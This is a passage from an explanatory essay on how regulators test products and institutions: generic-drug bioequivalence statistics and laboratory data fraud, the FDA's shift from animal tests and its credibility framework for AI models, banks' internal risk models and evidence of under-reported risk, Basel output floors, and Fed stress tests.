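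The test compares the copy with the original on two measurements, the peak concentration, which indicates how fast the body absorbs the drug, and the area under the curve of concentration over time, which gives the total amount absorbed. For each measurement, statisticians divide the copy's average by the original's and calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of ratios that fit the data. The whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%.

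The limits come from a judgement by FDA doctors that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration does not matter to patients. Neither drug's concentration may be more than 20% below the other's, so the upper limit for the copy is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 125% of the original's.

People often take this to mean that a generic can deliver a quarter more of the drug than the original, but in practice such a copy would almost never pass. Suppose a company tests a copy on 24 people, and each person's blood level varies by about 20% from one dose to the next. Statisticians work with logarithms here, and the interval is

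ln(ratio) ± 1.72 × 0.198 × √(2 ÷ 24) = ln(ratio) ± 0.098.

The 0.198 is the variation on the logarithmic scale, and 1.72 is the multiplier for 90% confidence with 24 volunteers. Converting back to the original scale gives an interval from the ratio divided by 1.10 to the ratio multiplied by 1.10. The table shows this calculation for copy A, copy B and a copy of a drug whose level varies much more.

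| | Average compared with original | Variation between doses | Volunteers | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 97% | 20% | 24 | 88% to 107% | Pass |
| Copy B | 116% | 20% | 24 | 105% to 128% | Fail |
| Copy C | 97% | 45% | 24 | 78% to 120% | Fail |
| Copy C again | 97% | 45% | 48 | 84% to 112% | Pass |

Copy B fails even though 116% is inside the limits. With this much variation, only a copy averaging between about 88% and 113% can pass. Copy C is as close to the original as copy A, but the company has to recruit more people to prove it.

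The FDA did not get the rule right at first. In the early years of its generics programme, it tested for a statistically significant difference between the two products. A poor copy could pass if the study was too imprecise to detect the difference, while a nearly perfect copy could fail in a very precise study. The agency then added a requirement about the size of difference a study could detect, which made it impossible for some highly variable drugs to pass. Under the current rule, an imprecise study makes it harder for the company's product to pass.

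### What 2,070 studies found

Davit and colleagues reviewed 2,070 of these studies, covering the generic tablets and capsules that the FDA approved from 1996 to 2007. On average, the generic differed from the original by 4.35% in peak concentration and 3.56% in total absorption. In nearly 98% of the studies, total absorption differed by less than 10%.

This is the FDA's own review, and it includes only studies that passed. A copy that is far off can't pass, so large differences could hardly have appeared in it. But in 81% of the studies, the copy's total absorption was within about 5% of the original's. If companies made the cheapest pill that would pass, we would expect many copies to be close to the limit for passing.

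Until July 2009, companies also did not have to submit their failed studies. A copy that truly delivers 20% too little of the drug has less than a 5% chance of passing any one study, but a company could repeat the study privately and submit only a pass. Davit and colleagues could not know how many failed studies had gone unsubmitted.

The standard conditions also leave out some patients and some ways of taking a drug. Before 2000 the volunteers were generally healthy young men, and very few studies since then have included anyone over 60. One company found that its generic version of cyclosporine, which stops patients from rejecting transplanted organs, matched the original when people drank it in water but not in apple juice. The FDA wrote a new bioequivalence regulation in response. Some neurologists also worry that a small change in blood levels might bring on a seizure in people with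 epilepsy, and the American Academy of Neurology opposes switching patients to generics without their doctor's approval.

Evidence from patients is mostly reassuring. Davit and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies of heart drugs in which generics and originals had similar results on nearly every clinical outcome. Makers of original drugs have a strong incentive to publicise a generic that fails, yet *Bioequivalence*, a review of the method, cites a literature search that found essentially no such cases. Two generics could each pass and still differ, because the FDA compares each one only with the original. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations* found that more than 80% were also bioequivalent to one another, and could not show a real difference between any of the rest.

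### Laboratories that invented the data

Drug companies often hire contract laboratories to run these studies. In autumn 2015 FDA inspectors visited one of them, Semler Research in Bangalore, and found a spreadsheet on its server. According to the FDA's letter to the company, the spreadsheet recorded that staff had substituted volunteers' blood samples so that studies would meet the bioequivalence criteria, and it listed at least 20 pairs of volunteers. When inspectors asked Semler to plot the results for these pairs, the curves were almost identical. Semler said it could not determine who had made the spreadsheet. In April 2016 the FDA (2016) told drug companies to repeat the studies that Semler had run for them.

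At Synapse Labs in Pune, the evidence came from the study results. In one study, the first half of the volunteers varied normally, but in the second half the copy and the original gave nearly the same result in one volunteer after another. In another, Synapse had replaced valid measurements with new ones, without which the study would have failed. In a study of an iron product, the first three groups of volunteers absorbed 18%, 36% and 22% more from the copy than from the original. Their combined ratio was 125%, with an interval reaching 134%, so the copy was failing badly. Then a fourth group absorbed 17% less from the copy, and the study passed.

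Synapse recalculated one study without the suspicious volunteers and pointed out that it still passed. The FDA replied in its 2024 letter that this did not explain how such similar curves had arisen. Synapse also noted that several regulators, including the FDA, had inspected it before without noticing a problem.

In *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), the FDA concluded that the data were false and told companies to repeat the studies elsewhere. It left the approved generics on the market but stopped rating them as interchangeable with the original, so pharmacists should no longer substitute them automatically. It had found no sign that the drugs were harming anyone, and perhaps most of them would have passed an honest study, but reports from doctors and patients are a crude way to detect a pill that works slightly less well.

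Contract laboratories had done this before, in India and elsewhere. A list in an FDA presentation begins with Cetero Research in Houston in 2011. In 2021 the agency rejected studies by two more laboratories, Panexcell and Synchron. BioSpace's *CRO Data Integrity Concerns Have Pharma Companies Scrambling to Repeat Bioequivalence Studies* reports that the rejections affected just over 100 drug applications and came two years after the inspections. In March 2025 the FDA rejected certain studies by Raptim Research, which it concluded had ["created and caused the submission of falsified data"](FDA).

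All of this was fraud in running the test, whereas Volkswagen tuned its cars to pass an honestly run test. The test conditions at Semler and Synapse were fine but the measurements were false, so a better test would not have helped, though inspections and statistical checks did. Tuning a pill to the test is also much harder than tuning a car. A pill cannot detect that it is being tested, and a company that wants its copy to match the original in volunteers' blood generally has to make a better copy.

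A generic manufacturer could still make a good batch for the trial and sell bad ones afterwards. Manufacturing went wrong after approval at Ranbaxy, an Indian company that made generic versions of drugs such as the cholesterol medicine Lipitor. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. According to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), the subsidiary admitted to selling adulterated drugs from two Indian factories, failing to file required reports and making false statements to the FDA. Eban's *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (2013) adds that the missing reports concerned drugs that did not meet their specifications, and that a court unsealed a whistleblower's lawsuit against the company on the day of the plea. Ranbaxy paid $500 million, including $150 million in the criminal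 case, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). A bioequivalence study cannot prevent this kind of crime because it does not test the pills that a factory makes years later.

### From "animal" to "nonclinical"

Before a company can give a new drug to people, it must show the FDA that doing so is reasonably safe. From 1938, this meant testing the drug on animals, according to *Ask Your Senators to Support the FDA Modernization Act 3.0* by the campaign group Species Unite. The statute required "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)", and *FDA Modernization Act 2.0* (Critser, 2023) explains that people read this as making animal tests compulsory.

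The law on animal tests never specified the procedure as tightly as the FDA specifies a bioequivalence study. It did not name a species, dose or pass mark, although companies normally ran a common set of studies to find a safe starting dose and the organs at risk. The choice of species can greatly affect the result. Thalidomide, for example, severely deforms rabbit foetuses but has little effect on those of rats and mice.

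In December 2022 Congress passed the *FDA Modernization Act 2.0*, which replaced the law's earlier wording with "nonclinical tests". These can use cells, organ chips (small devices in which living human cells grow under conditions like those in the body), computer models or animals. The company chooses which tests to use, and the FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough.

In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for making animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, drugs that copy the immune system's proteins. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites the roadmap's figure of 144 monkeys for a typical antibody programme. At up to $50,000 each, the monkeys alone could cost $7.2 million.

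The FDA's regulations referred to animal tests until 21 September 2026, when the agency issued a rule replacing the term. The FDA (2026) says that the rule does not prohibit animal studies or change the standard of evidence. On the same day, it opened a database with 25 examples of how companies had used other methods. Both houses of Congress had already passed versions of the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), which would order a similar change. The Senate passed its version in December 2025 and the House in July 2026, but as of October they had not agreed on a single text.

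### Context of use

When a company submits an unfamiliar test, the FDA first asks what decision the test is meant to support, which the agency calls the "context of use". Its draft guidance, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), gives examples such as choosing a dose, deciding how closely to monitor trial patients, explaining a side effect and justifying the decision to leave out an animal species.

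The other questions depend on the answer. The company should show that the method is relevant to human biology, so a liver model needs the right kinds of liver cells. It should show that the method is reliable, including by testing it on drugs with known effects and checking that the device does not absorb the drug. The method also has to help with the decision in question. If an older method exists, the company should show that the new one identifies the risk at least as well.

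A method can therefore be good enough for one decision but not another. The FDA may even consider an unvalidated method as part of a larger body of evidence. When it announced the draft, the FDA also contrasted validated new methods with "unvalidated animal models". That criticism is fair, because animal tests became standard without having to meet these criteria.

### Twenty-seven drugs on a liver chip

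The best-known candidate is a chip that imitates the human liver. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, used it to test 27 drugs whose effects on patients' livers were already known. *Revolutionizing drug development*, a review of organ chips, reports that the researchers pumped fluid through 870 chips, each with two channels separated by a porous membrane. They measured substances such as albumin, a protein that healthy liver cells produce, and compared the results with earlier results from animals and small balls of liver cells.

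The chip flagged 87% of the harmful drugs and none of the harmless ones. That is impressive, but 27 drugs is a small sample. If ten of them were harmless, for example, a chip that wrongly flags a quarter of harmless drugs would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. Many of the researchers worked for Emulate, which makes the chip, although others came from Harvard and two large drug companies.

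The comparison is also biased against animal tests. Drugs known to have injured patients' livers had already passed animal testing, or they would not have reached patients. A list of such drugs therefore makes animal tests look worse than they are, and it cannot show how the chip would perform on the drugs that animal tests stopped.

The context of use determines how much these weaknesses matter. Say a company uses the chip in addition to animal tests, and 100 harmful drugs get past the animals. If the chip performs as it did in the study, it will catch 87 that would otherwise have gone on to people. If the company uses the chip instead of animal tests, nobody knows how many other harmful drugs would get through, including those that damage the heart or the kidneys. According to Nexithon Technologies, the FDA had not qualified the chip as of October 2026. Qualification would let companies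 rely on it for a stated use without arguing the case each time.

### When the evidence comes from an AI model

The FDA applies the same idea to AI. In January 2025 it published a draft framework for judging whether an AI model is credible enough to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The framework does not cover AI that companies use to discover drugs.

The company first states the question and the model's context of use, then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to identify which trial patients can safely go home after a dose instead of staying for 24 hours of observation. If the model alone decides, both factors are high. In another, a model checks how full the vials of an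 injected drug are. A wrong dose could harm patients, but staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch, so the decision relies less on the model.

The company then writes a plan for testing the model, ideally discussing it with the agency before carrying it out. It reports any departures from the plan and judges whether the model is adequate. If it is not, the company can collect more data or add other evidence so that less depends on the model. The FDA expects more proof for riskier uses, but the draft sets no numerical pass mark. Regulators of driverless cars treat simulations in much the same way.

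### When a single test is enough

The bioequivalence test works because the question is the same for every generic, and the test always answers it by comparing the generic with a pill already on sale. The measurements are made directly in people. The 80% limit is meaningful because the original's effects in patients at a known blood concentration have already been established. The FDA still makes exceptions, such as adjusting the limits for highly variable drugs, but they are few enough to write down.

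There is usually nothing to compare a new drug with, and it may cause harm in ways that nobody has seen before. No single test could cover every possible harm, and animal testing was a fixed method even though the safety questions change with each drug.

Some safety questions, however, are narrow enough for a fixed test. Scientists understand fairly well how a chemical makes the skin allergic, and an international guideline now sets out which combinations of non-animal tests can predict whether one will. The FDA has accepted such tests in place of tests on mice. In its draft, the agency says it could formally adopt other methods as it gains confidence in them, so some of the freedom that companies gained in 2022 may last only until regulators know which methods work.

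Not all companies want to give up animal tests, either. RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing* reports that groups representing drug companies and laboratories asked the FDA in 2026 to let them choose when to rely on animal tests for cancer drugs. Foreign regulators are another obstacle, because a company that sells worldwide gains little from skipping an animal study if another country still requires it. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* lists international harmonisation among the remaining problems.

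A company that can choose its methods could also test a drug on several kinds of chip and base its case on the one that found no harm. The FDA's draft guidance has criteria for whether a method works, but none for how many methods the company tried first. The agency didn't require generic drug companies to submit every study until 25 years after the 1984 law.

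## Bank capital: banks measure their own risk

A generic drug company can compare its pill with the original, but a bank has no similar reference for measuring its risk. Losses on this year's loans may take years to appear, and a large bank's trading positions change all day. Since the 1990s, supervisors have let large banks calculate their risk with their own statistical models, called internal models, if the supervisor approves them. The result helps to set how much capital the bank must have, so the bank saves money when its model produces a low figure.

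### Why capital depends on risk

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. A bank whose €100 of loans are funded by €92 of deposits and other debts, and €8 of capital, can lose €8 before its depositors and other lenders lose money. More capital makes failure less likely, but it also spreads the same profit over more of the shareholders' money, so banks usually want less capital than regulators do.

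A rule that demanded the same capital for every asset would push banks towards riskier loans, because a new restaurant pays more interest than the German government. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from the main economies agree on common standards, tried to solve this problem in 1988. Its first accord, Basel I, sorted assets into a few categories with fixed risk weights. Loans to companies counted in full, most home mortgages at half their value, and bonds of rich countries' governments at zero. A bank needed capital of at least 8% of the weighted total.

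Basel I mostly left out the risk that bonds, shares and currencies would fall in price. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for this market risk, but banks wanted to use their own models. The Committee agreed to let them, and its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes the decision as a response to "the industry's request". The standard formula remained available as an alternative. In the United States, regulators required banks with significant market risk to use their own models (Federal Register, 1996).

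### One bad day in a hundred

Those models calculate value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a stated share of days. If a bank's model estimates that the bank's current holdings will lose more than €10 million on only 1% of trading days, its one-day value-at-risk at 99% confidence is €10 million. Value-at-risk does not measure how large the losses on that 1% of days could be.

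The 1996 rules use a ten-day period, because a bank's losses can build up before it has sold its holdings. Banks may convert a one-day figure by multiplying it by the square root of ten. The capital charge is three times the average of the past 60 business days, or the latest figure if that is higher. For a bank with a steady one-day figure of €10 million, the charge is

3 × √10 × €10 million ≈ €95 million.

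Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high. The Basel Committee kept it because real markets have more extreme days than most models assume, the past is an unreliable guide to the future, and models usually ignore trading within the day.

The supervisor also checks the model against actual results, which is called back-testing. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), banks count their "exceptions" every quarter, meaning the days in the past year on which they lost more than the one-day figure. A correct model should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, and five or more normally raise the multiplier.

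| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance with a correct model | Chance with a model that covers only 98% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% |

Bad luck alone can push a correct model over the line. If each day is independent, the chance that it has five or more exceptions is

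1 − Σ C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.108, summing over k = 0 to 4.

So about one honest bank in nine would fail the test in any given year. For that reason, a bank with five to nine exceptions can avoid the increase if it shows that its model is sound. With ten or more exceptions, the increase is almost automatic.

The opposite mistake, passing an inaccurate model, is more common. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a model that covers 98% of days instead of 99% gives a figure about 12% too low, and it has a 44% chance of staying below five exceptions. Even a bank that is caught faces about the same charge as if it had reported honestly. Suppose an honest figure would be €100 million, with a charge of €300 million. If the bank reports €88 million, its charge is only €264 million. Five exceptions would raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 and the charge to about €299 million.

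The Committee chose the increases to bring a weak model back to the 99% standard, and they roughly do. But the bank then holds only the capital it should have held from the start, and it keeps whatever it saved by holding less before. The real deterrent is the supervisor's power to withdraw approval of the model, which the Committee reserves for severe problems.

### When banks run short of capital

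A bank short of capital has the most to gain from the delay, since it can raise money later, when its shares may have recovered. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether such banks report too little risk. They collected 497 quarterly observations of value-at-risk figures and exceptions from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks, covering 2002 to 2013.

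Counting exceptions is a clever test because a bank's appetite for risk cannot explain an excess of them. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher value-at-risk, but its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in a hundred.

The economists found that when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, and a correct model should produce about 0.63. The economists compared each bank with its own average and controlled for anything that affected all banks in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor a general market panic can explain the result. The effect was stronger for banks with large trading businesses, after a bank's share price fell, and when the financial system was under stress.

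A less sinister explanation is that a bank with a model unsuited to the 2008 crisis lost money, which reduced its equity, and then kept losing more than the model predicted. To distinguish between the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used the line between four and five exceptions. A bank that has crossed it already faces extra scrutiny, so it has less reason to avoid another exception. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. The economists argue that the quality of a model is unlikely to change suddenly at that line. That is reasonable, but turbulent weeks tend to cluster, so a bank that has just had a fifth exception may still be in a turbulent period.

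They also found that value-at-risk, which should rise when markets have been volatile, rose less at banks with little equity. This fits a mechanism in which those banks chose assumptions that gave recent volatility less weight.

Between 2002 and 2006, banks' models mostly overstated risk. Exceptions averaged 0.09 per quarter, a seventh of the expected number. From 2007 to 2009 the average was 1.52, and UBS, a Swiss bank, had 25 in a single quarter. Almost any model looks good in a quiet market, so supervisors learned which ones were bad only after the losses had happened.

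### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan, the largest American bank, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The traders worked in London for the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Their positions were so big that rivals nicknamed one of the traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale.

The bank used value-at-risk to limit its traders' risk-taking and to inform investors. In January 2012 the unit exceeded its limit and pushed the entire bank over its own. At the end of the month, the bank introduced a new model for the unit. The unit's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, so it was back under its limit without selling anything. By the end of March, the portfolio had grown to about $157 billion, three times its size at the start of the year.

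In April JPMorgan reported that the unit's value-at-risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

The bank's own investigation found that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look about half as volatile as it was. This was probably a mistake, but the people who wanted a lower figure had pressed for the model's approval, and nobody had much reason to look for errors in a favorable result.

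New capital rules also required JPMorgan to use a different model to estimate how much the portfolio could lose over a year. Early in 2012, that model's estimate was $6.3 billion. A risk manager in the unit dismissed it as "garbage", according to the US Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses. British and American regulators later fined the bank more than $1 billion.

### A lower default estimate for the same loan

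Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004, extended internal models from trading to ordinary lending. The regulator writes the formula for the risk weight, and the bank supplies the numbers that go into it. The most important of these is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to meet its debts within a year. Banks can also estimate how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted.

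Take a three-year loan of €100 million to a company, on which the bank expects to lose 35% in a default. If the bank puts the probability of default at 1.5%, the risk weight is about 90%, and the minimum capital is

€100 million × 0.90 × 0.08 = €7.2 million.

If the bank lowers the estimate to 0.8%, the risk weight falls to about 75% and the required capital to €6 million. The same €7.2 million of shareholders' money would then support a loan of €120 million, although nothing about the borrower has changed.

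The lower estimate is hard to prove wrong. If 100 independent loans each have a true default probability of 1.5% a year, none defaults in about 22% of years. At 0.8%, none defaults in about 45% of years. A supervisor would need many loans or many years to tell the two apart, but can check a trading model's forecasts against results every day.

The best evidence that banks used this freedom to report less risk comes from Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. Larger banks mostly chose the internal models, but the supervisor approved them one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under its own models and others still under the standard weights, awaiting approval. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses this overlap to compare how the same banks treated loans for which a low risk estimate reduced required capital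 and loans for which it did not.

In a summary of an early draft, Haselmann and Vig (2015) report that banks gave lower default probabilities to the loans already under the models, yet more of those loans defaulted. The pattern held for loans to the same company in the same year, and in every year until 2012. In a later draft, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, which is as large as the estimate itself for a loan like the one above.

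Banks also charged more interest on the loans they rated as less risky. This is the most damaging finding, because a bank that believed its own estimates would have charged less. The order in which models were approved could have distorted the comparison, but the supervisor approved each model only once it trusted it, so the approved portfolios should have had the more reliable estimates. In the published version, banks with more to gain under-reported risk more.

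### Different banks, same borrower

Banks often share a large loan, and each has to estimate the borrower's probability of default. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared these estimates for 15 very large banks that reported to American supervisors. Their data cover 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013.

Researchers compared each bank's risk estimate for a loan with the median estimate of the banks that shared it. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A core capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimate 0.07 points lower. The gap in estimates between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted amount of a typical loan by a third.

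Three findings count against the idea that poorly capitalised banks are just more optimistic. The link persisted when the economists compared each bank with itself over time. It was stronger for large and risky loans, which affect the capital ratio most, and for loans to private companies, whose accounts outsiders can't easily check. Weakly capitalised banks' default estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, as if the lending staff were using information that had not reached the supervisor. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reaches the same conclusions.

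The American study compares banks' risk estimates with the median estimate, which may itself be wrong, so it shows which banks reported less risk than their peers but not which were right. The German study compares estimates with actual defaults, but it covers only one country, in years that included a financial crisis. The two studies have mostly different weaknesses, and their results agree in direction.

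### Seventeen answers to one question

In 2013, the Basel Committee asked 17 banks from nine countries to run their approved models on identical imaginary trading portfolios. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that the capital required for a diversified portfolio of simpler products ranged from €8.6 million to €18.5 million. With complex products added, the range was €6.3 million to €19.7 million, so one bank would have needed about three times as much capital as another for the same holdings.

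Supervisors caused some of the differences by giving banks different multipliers. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributes about a quarter of the variation in the first round, which covered 15 banks, to these multipliers. In the second round, setting every multiplier to three hardly narrowed the range. The main causes were modelling choices that the rules allowed, such as how many years of price data to use. These results do not show that the banks with low figures were cheating, and the exercise did not try to establish which figures were right.

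The results for loans were less alarming. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) summarises a test in which 32 banks assessed the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but not on how risky they were. For the outliers, the differences could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points, while most banks were closer together. In a wider sample of more than 100 banks, most of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in the banks' assets, which risk weights are meant to reflect.

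### What fixed weights did

The case for models starts with the failings of Basel I. A loan to a company needed €8 of capital per €100 whether the company was Siemens or a firm close to bankruptcy. Banks could earn a higher rate by lending to the weaker firm, taking more risk without holding more capital. They could also sell their safest loans to investors and keep the riskiest, since both needed the same capital. Credit lines of up to one year needed none, so many banks began to offer lines of 364 days.

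Basel I was open to the same kind of gaming as the exhaust test, because banks knew exactly where the weights were wrong. They could exploit the errors without breaking the rules or misreporting anything. A model that distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones removes much of the reward for doing so. The agreement between banks on how to rank borrowers also suggests that their models contain real information, even if their estimates of the level of risk are unreliable.

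Models may also have improved risk management. Before using one to calculate its capital requirement, a bank had to meet standards for risk control, including having an independent risk control unit. This management-based regulation made banks compare their forecasts with their results. The Committee hoped that the back-test would reward better models, but under capital rules a bank benefits more directly from a low risk figure than from an accurate one. Even a bank with one of the largest risk departments in the world approved the London Whale's model.

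A single official model could also be dangerous, because if every bank used it, they would all buy the assets whose risk it understated and try to sell them at the same time. The Basel Committee gives this as a reason to want some diversity in models, though that hardly justifies a threefold range.

Haselmann and Vig draw the opposite conclusion from their German results and favour simpler, more transparent rules. Their strongest point is that the models gave larger banks a competitive advantage. Only those banks could afford to adopt the models, and they got lower capital charges and increased their lending by about 9% compared with banks that kept the standard weights.

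### How far the banks wrote the rules

In 1996 the Committee gave banks the main thing they had asked for, and some of the details. It dropped a plan to make them calculate value-at-risk over two different periods of past data. It also let them assume that gains in one market would partly offset losses in another, which lowers total value-at-risk. But it kept the multiplier, and because banks had given little evidence that their models captured the risks of individual securities, it required the capital charge for those risks to be at least half the standard charge.

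During the Basel II negotiations, large banks lobbied the Basel Committee through their international association, the Institute of International Finance, to accept complete models of credit risk. The Committee did not go that far and kept control of the formula. In October 2003, after banks objected to the draft, it agreed that capital had to cover only unexpected losses, with provisions covering expected ones.

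In a trial run at 26 American banks, Basel II reduced total required capital by 15.5%, although the Committee had meant to keep the overall level about the same. American regulators responded by delaying the new rules and adding temporary limits on how far capital could fall. The industry had strong influence, particularly because few people outside the banks understood the models, but supervisors who served only the banks would not have responded this way.

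### The reply: floors and fewer models

After the 2008 crisis, the Committee first tightened the rules for models, for instance by adding a second value-at-risk figure based on a period of severe stress. In 2017 it changed course and limited how much banks could gain from using models. Under the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure the standard weights would give.

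Suppose the standard weights put a bank's total at €100 billion and its models put it at €55 billion. The floor raises the total to €72.5 billion, and the minimum capital at 8% from €4.4 billion to €5.8 billion. Once the floor applies, lowering a default estimate further does not reduce the bank's required capital. If the bank's models instead produced €90 billion, it could still reduce its requirement by shading its estimates downward, until the total had fallen by €17.5 billion to the floor. A bank held at the floor also has a reason to look for assets whose standard weights are too low for their risk, which was a problem under Basel I.

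The same package withdrew models where data are thin. Banks may no longer use them for shareholdings or for losses from fraud and system failures, and they may not estimate their own losses in default on loans to large companies. For trading, the Committee is replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Unlike value-at-risk, this measure reflects how large the losses on those days are. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also provides for back-testing individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level must return to the standard method.

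The Committee cannot make law, and governments have adopted these changes at different speeds. The EU has applied the output floor since January 2025. The floor started at 50%, is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. Loans to companies without a credit rating and safe mortgages get some relief until the end of 2032. The EU has twice postponed the new trading rules, most recently to January 2027, so that its banks would not face them long before American banks do.

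Britain's version is due to start in January 2027, except for the part that lets banks use models for trading, which is due a year later. The full floor is due from 2030.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led regulators to make the largest banks calculate their capital requirements twice, once with models and once with the American standard weights, and meet the stricter result. This works like a floor of 100%, and supervisors add a requirement based on stress tests that they run themselves. In 2023 American regulators proposed to end the use of internal models for credit risk, in a package that they estimated would raise the largest banks' capital requirements by 16%. Banks campaigned against it, including with television advertisements during football games. In 2024 the regulators offered to cut the increase to 9%, but they never adopted either version. In 2025 new leaders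 at the agencies set out to write a less strict one.

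## Bank stress tests: the regulator runs the model

An output floor limits how much a bank can gain from its own models. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), doesn't use the banks' models in its annual stress test. It describes a hypothetical severe recession, uses its own models to calculate how much capital each large bank would lose, and bases part of the bank's capital requirement on the result. The bank supplies data about its business but has no say in the method.

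The Fed first did this in February 2009, when investors did not know which banks would survive the financial crisis. It tested the 19 largest banking groups and, unusually for a supervisor, published the results for each. The Treasury offered capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise the money privately. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) calls this offer critical to the test's credibility. The Fed then made the test annual, and the Dodd-Frank Act wrote stress testing into law.

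### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

The 2026 scenario had unemployment rising by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices falling by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed applied it to 32 banks. The full scenario is more detailed, because the models need a figure for every variable in every quarter. The 2014 scenario gave the paths of 28 variables over nine quarters.

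Banks send the Fed records of their lending, in many cases loan by loan, along with their securities, trading positions, income and costs. For each kind of loan, a Fed model estimates how many borrowers would default in the scenario and how much the bank would lose on them. In the 2014 test, the average projected loss was 4.6% on ordinary mortgages and 15.6% on credit cards. Other models project the income the bank would still earn. The Fed applies the same models to every bank, so two banks with identical loans get the same projected loan losses, whereas banks using internal models gave very different estimates for the same borrower. But an error in the Fed's model affects the results of every bank. Hirtle and Lehnert, two Fed economists, argue that the philosophy behind these modelling decisions matters a great deal but has received less attention than the design of scenarios.

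The Fed adds up income and losses quarter by quarter to find how far the bank's capital would fall as a share of its risk-weighted assets. Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) explains how this becomes a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = largest projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%.

A bank needs this buffer on top of a basic 4.5%, and the eight American banks that matter most to the world's financial system also pay a surcharge. Suppose one of them has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a surcharge of 1.5% and yearly dividends equal to 0.4% of those assets. If its projected fall is 2.8 points, the average for the tested banks in 2024, it needs

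4.5 + (2.8 + 0.4) + 1.5 = 9.2%,

or $92 billion. With a fall of 1.6 points, the 2026 figure, the sum in brackets is only 2.0, so the minimum of 2.5% applies and the bank needs $85 billion. A bank that drops below its requirement has to restrict dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

Banks also run stress tests on themselves. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) describes two kinds. In one, banks used their own models to estimate their losses in the Fed's scenarios and published the results. In the other, banks also wrote the scenario. The Fed has since dropped the second kind for most purposes. A bank knows better than the Fed what would hurt it most, but it also has an incentive to choose a milder scenario. In Europe, supervisors write the scenario and the rules, banks run the models, and supervisors challenge the results.

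In the United States only the Fed's projections set the buffer, but for years the Fed also judged how well banks planned their capital. In 2014 it failed Citigroup because of weaknesses in the bank's internal processes that had little to do with its projected losses.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

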